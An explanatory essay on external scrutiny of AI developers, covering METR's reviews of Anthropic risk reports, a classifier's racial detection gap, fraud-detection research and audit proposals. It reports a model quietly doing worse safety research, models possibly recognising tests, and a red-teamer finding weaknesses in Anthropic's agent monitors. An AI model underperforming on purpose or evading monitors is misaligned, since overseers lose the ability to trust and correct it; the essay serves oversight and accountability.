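Rodriguez and colleagues chose a less flattering result from the same card. The classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The test images may differ from those the tool will process in use, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure what people look like. Even so, organizations that use the tool now have a reason to set its thresholds differently or add more human review.

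Outsiders could hardly have measured this themselves, because possessing the images is a crime in most places. OpenAI had worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which gave it controlled access to data from past cases. Rodriguez and colleagues praised OpenAI for publishing the gap and said it should now investigate the cause. They added that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are any better, since their developers don't publish cards. (One of the five co-authors is Margaret Mitchell, whose 2019 proposal for model cards asked for results by group.)

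OpenAI also reported that month that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Outsiders were unlikely to discover this alone. They could have tested for it, but they would first have needed a reason to suspect it, whereas OpenAI's staff had watched the model do the work. Other researchers can now look for the same behavior in other companies' models.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

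METR can find more than most readers because Anthropic shows it nonpublic material. The arrangement began with a 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models together with two critical reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. The report team largely agreed with both reviews but didn't accept every concern.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehavior was very low, but doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognized them as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

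The most detailed dispute is in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. Anthropic had concluded in its February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, based mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR obtained the questionnaire. According to the review, the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

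The answer "unlikely" covers far too wide a range of probabilities. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 30% chance that the model met the threshold, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed it did. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also thought the wording might push employees toward reassuring answers, since the table containing the question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

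Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But a company that questions only the people whose answers suggest danger can expect any changes to make the model look safer.

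One of the five never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic counted this person as a no. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue. An accurate report would have said that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and published a second version of its review that assumed the correction.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had no such record of public use when it decided to release the model, and it will not have one for a model it never releases.

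### Evidence the public can't see

METR's next investigation was much larger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training and interviews with staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The team was far from certain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

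The investigation changed how METR read the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic had told the public that AI wasn't yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version said it was plausible that the company had passed that point. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

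Outsiders would have struggled to see this acceleration from public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI) explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. That argument no longer held once the data included internal models, which raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

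But readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

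METR's other review of the August report, on misalignment, had no such gaps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight. Comparing three of the year's reviews suggests why:

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research | The February report, a confidential supplement and answers to questions | Nothing |
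| October 2026 | Misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Nothing |
| November 2026 | The pace of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data, unreleased models' scores and staff interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's first two reviews but made no important changes to them. It cut heavily only from the third, when METR had seen much more of the company's confidential information. Three reviews are too few to prove a pattern, but a company that shares more secrets with a reviewer will naturally have more to remove from the review.

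On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee. Anthropic says it is worried that competitors will learn from the details. A confidential copy would largely address this, unless the company expects the committee to leak it.

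A member of Parliament would have had little reason to ask about these measurements if METR hadn't published its findings, and METR couldn't have made the measurements without Anthropic's cooperation. In this case, disclosure to one group of outsiders led another group to ask for more.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

All these findings depended on a company choosing to publish something or give outsiders access. Accounting scandals show what outsiders can find when a company doesn't want to disclose a problem. In *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006), Gregory Miller studied 263 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting violations. The press had raised the problem at 75 of them, or 29%, before the company or the SEC announced it.

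Some of those articles repeated allegations by analysts, auditors or people suing the company, while others contained the reporters' own analysis. Judging by share prices, only the articles with original analysis gave investors new information, and the business press was more likely to write them. Reporters also favored companies that interested many readers and frauds that were easier to investigate. A hidden problem at a well-known AI company would easily interest many readers, but a flaw in how the company tests internal models would probably be hard to investigate.

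In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales looked at 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and identified who had brought each one to light. No single group dominated:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of detections | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Whistleblowers at AI companies |
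| The media | 13% | Reporters who investigate beyond the card |
| Industry regulators | 13% | The EU's AI Office and state agencies |
| Auditors | 10% | Outside evaluators such as METR |
| The SEC | 7% | The SEC, for companies that sell shares |

The rest came from others, including analysts, competitors and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Auditors had a legal right to inspect the accounts every year, yet they revealed fewer frauds than employees or reporters. That count may understate their value, because a company that expects an audit may not attempt fraud. Both studies also leave out undiscovered frauds, so neither can show what share of fraud any group catches.

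Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the government pays people who expose fraud against it, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards weren't available. They also had good reasons to keep quiet, since 82% of the whistleblowers whose names became public said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their job.

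Employees of AI companies have faced similar pressure. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares for this reason, and dropped the terms. No system card would have mentioned these terms, although they affected how much outsiders could learn about the company. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties, so an employee may have more to gain by reporting that a company misled its investors than that it misled the public.

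Independent testers can find problems that a company's own staff have missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. Courts, unlike testers, can order a company to hand over documents, as the lawsuits over pirated books showed. But a court acts only when someone sues, usually after the harm has occurred.

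### What regular audits would add

Several proposals would make outside checks more regular. The least demanding would make existing reviews easier to judge. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest that every evaluation report should state who did the work, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the result.

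They scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to early 2025 on these points, from 0 for saying nothing to 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access, and 0.15 for selection and payment. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. METR's own report of January 2025 scored 0 on access. Its 2026 reviews explain near the top what Anthropic showed it and what the company could remove, so practice can improve quickly.

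Brundage and colleagues propose full audits, in which independent experts would use confidential information to check a company's claims. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend that the leading companies soon adopt the second, which requires more internal access and less reliance on what the company says. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, the highest of which could let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

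The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would also set their own criteria and look at the whole company, whereas METR reviewed sections that Anthropic had written. The proposal includes addiction to AI and help with self-harm among the risks to examine, neither of which is on the main companies' lists of tracked dangers. Several members of the group work for organizations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in the idea.

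Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how much of their internal computing goes to models used inside the company, how long these models work without a person steering them, and whether staff have tried to get a model past its monitors. Companies may object that this would reveal their research strategy or help a misbehaving model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators, but they concede that a company's reputation could still suffer if the evaluators dislike what they find.

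Independence is harder to arrange. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. The second point weakens the comparison, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

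METR openly questioned in its November review whether Anthropic had already crossed a threshold, which is evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. The redactions support a milder version, because Anthropic still decided what evidence the public could see. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want new ways of paying auditors, who otherwise depend on the companies they judge.

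Giving auditors secrets also creates another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that held results from unreleased models would be a more attractive target. To reduce the risk, auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

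Thorough reviews also take time from both auditors and company staff. METR began its official review of the February report on March 6 and published it on May 8. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by the time it was published, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for ten weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to monitor companies continuously and to withdraw a finding automatically when the facts behind it change. If the company lets them stay, evaluators working inside it could do this more easily.
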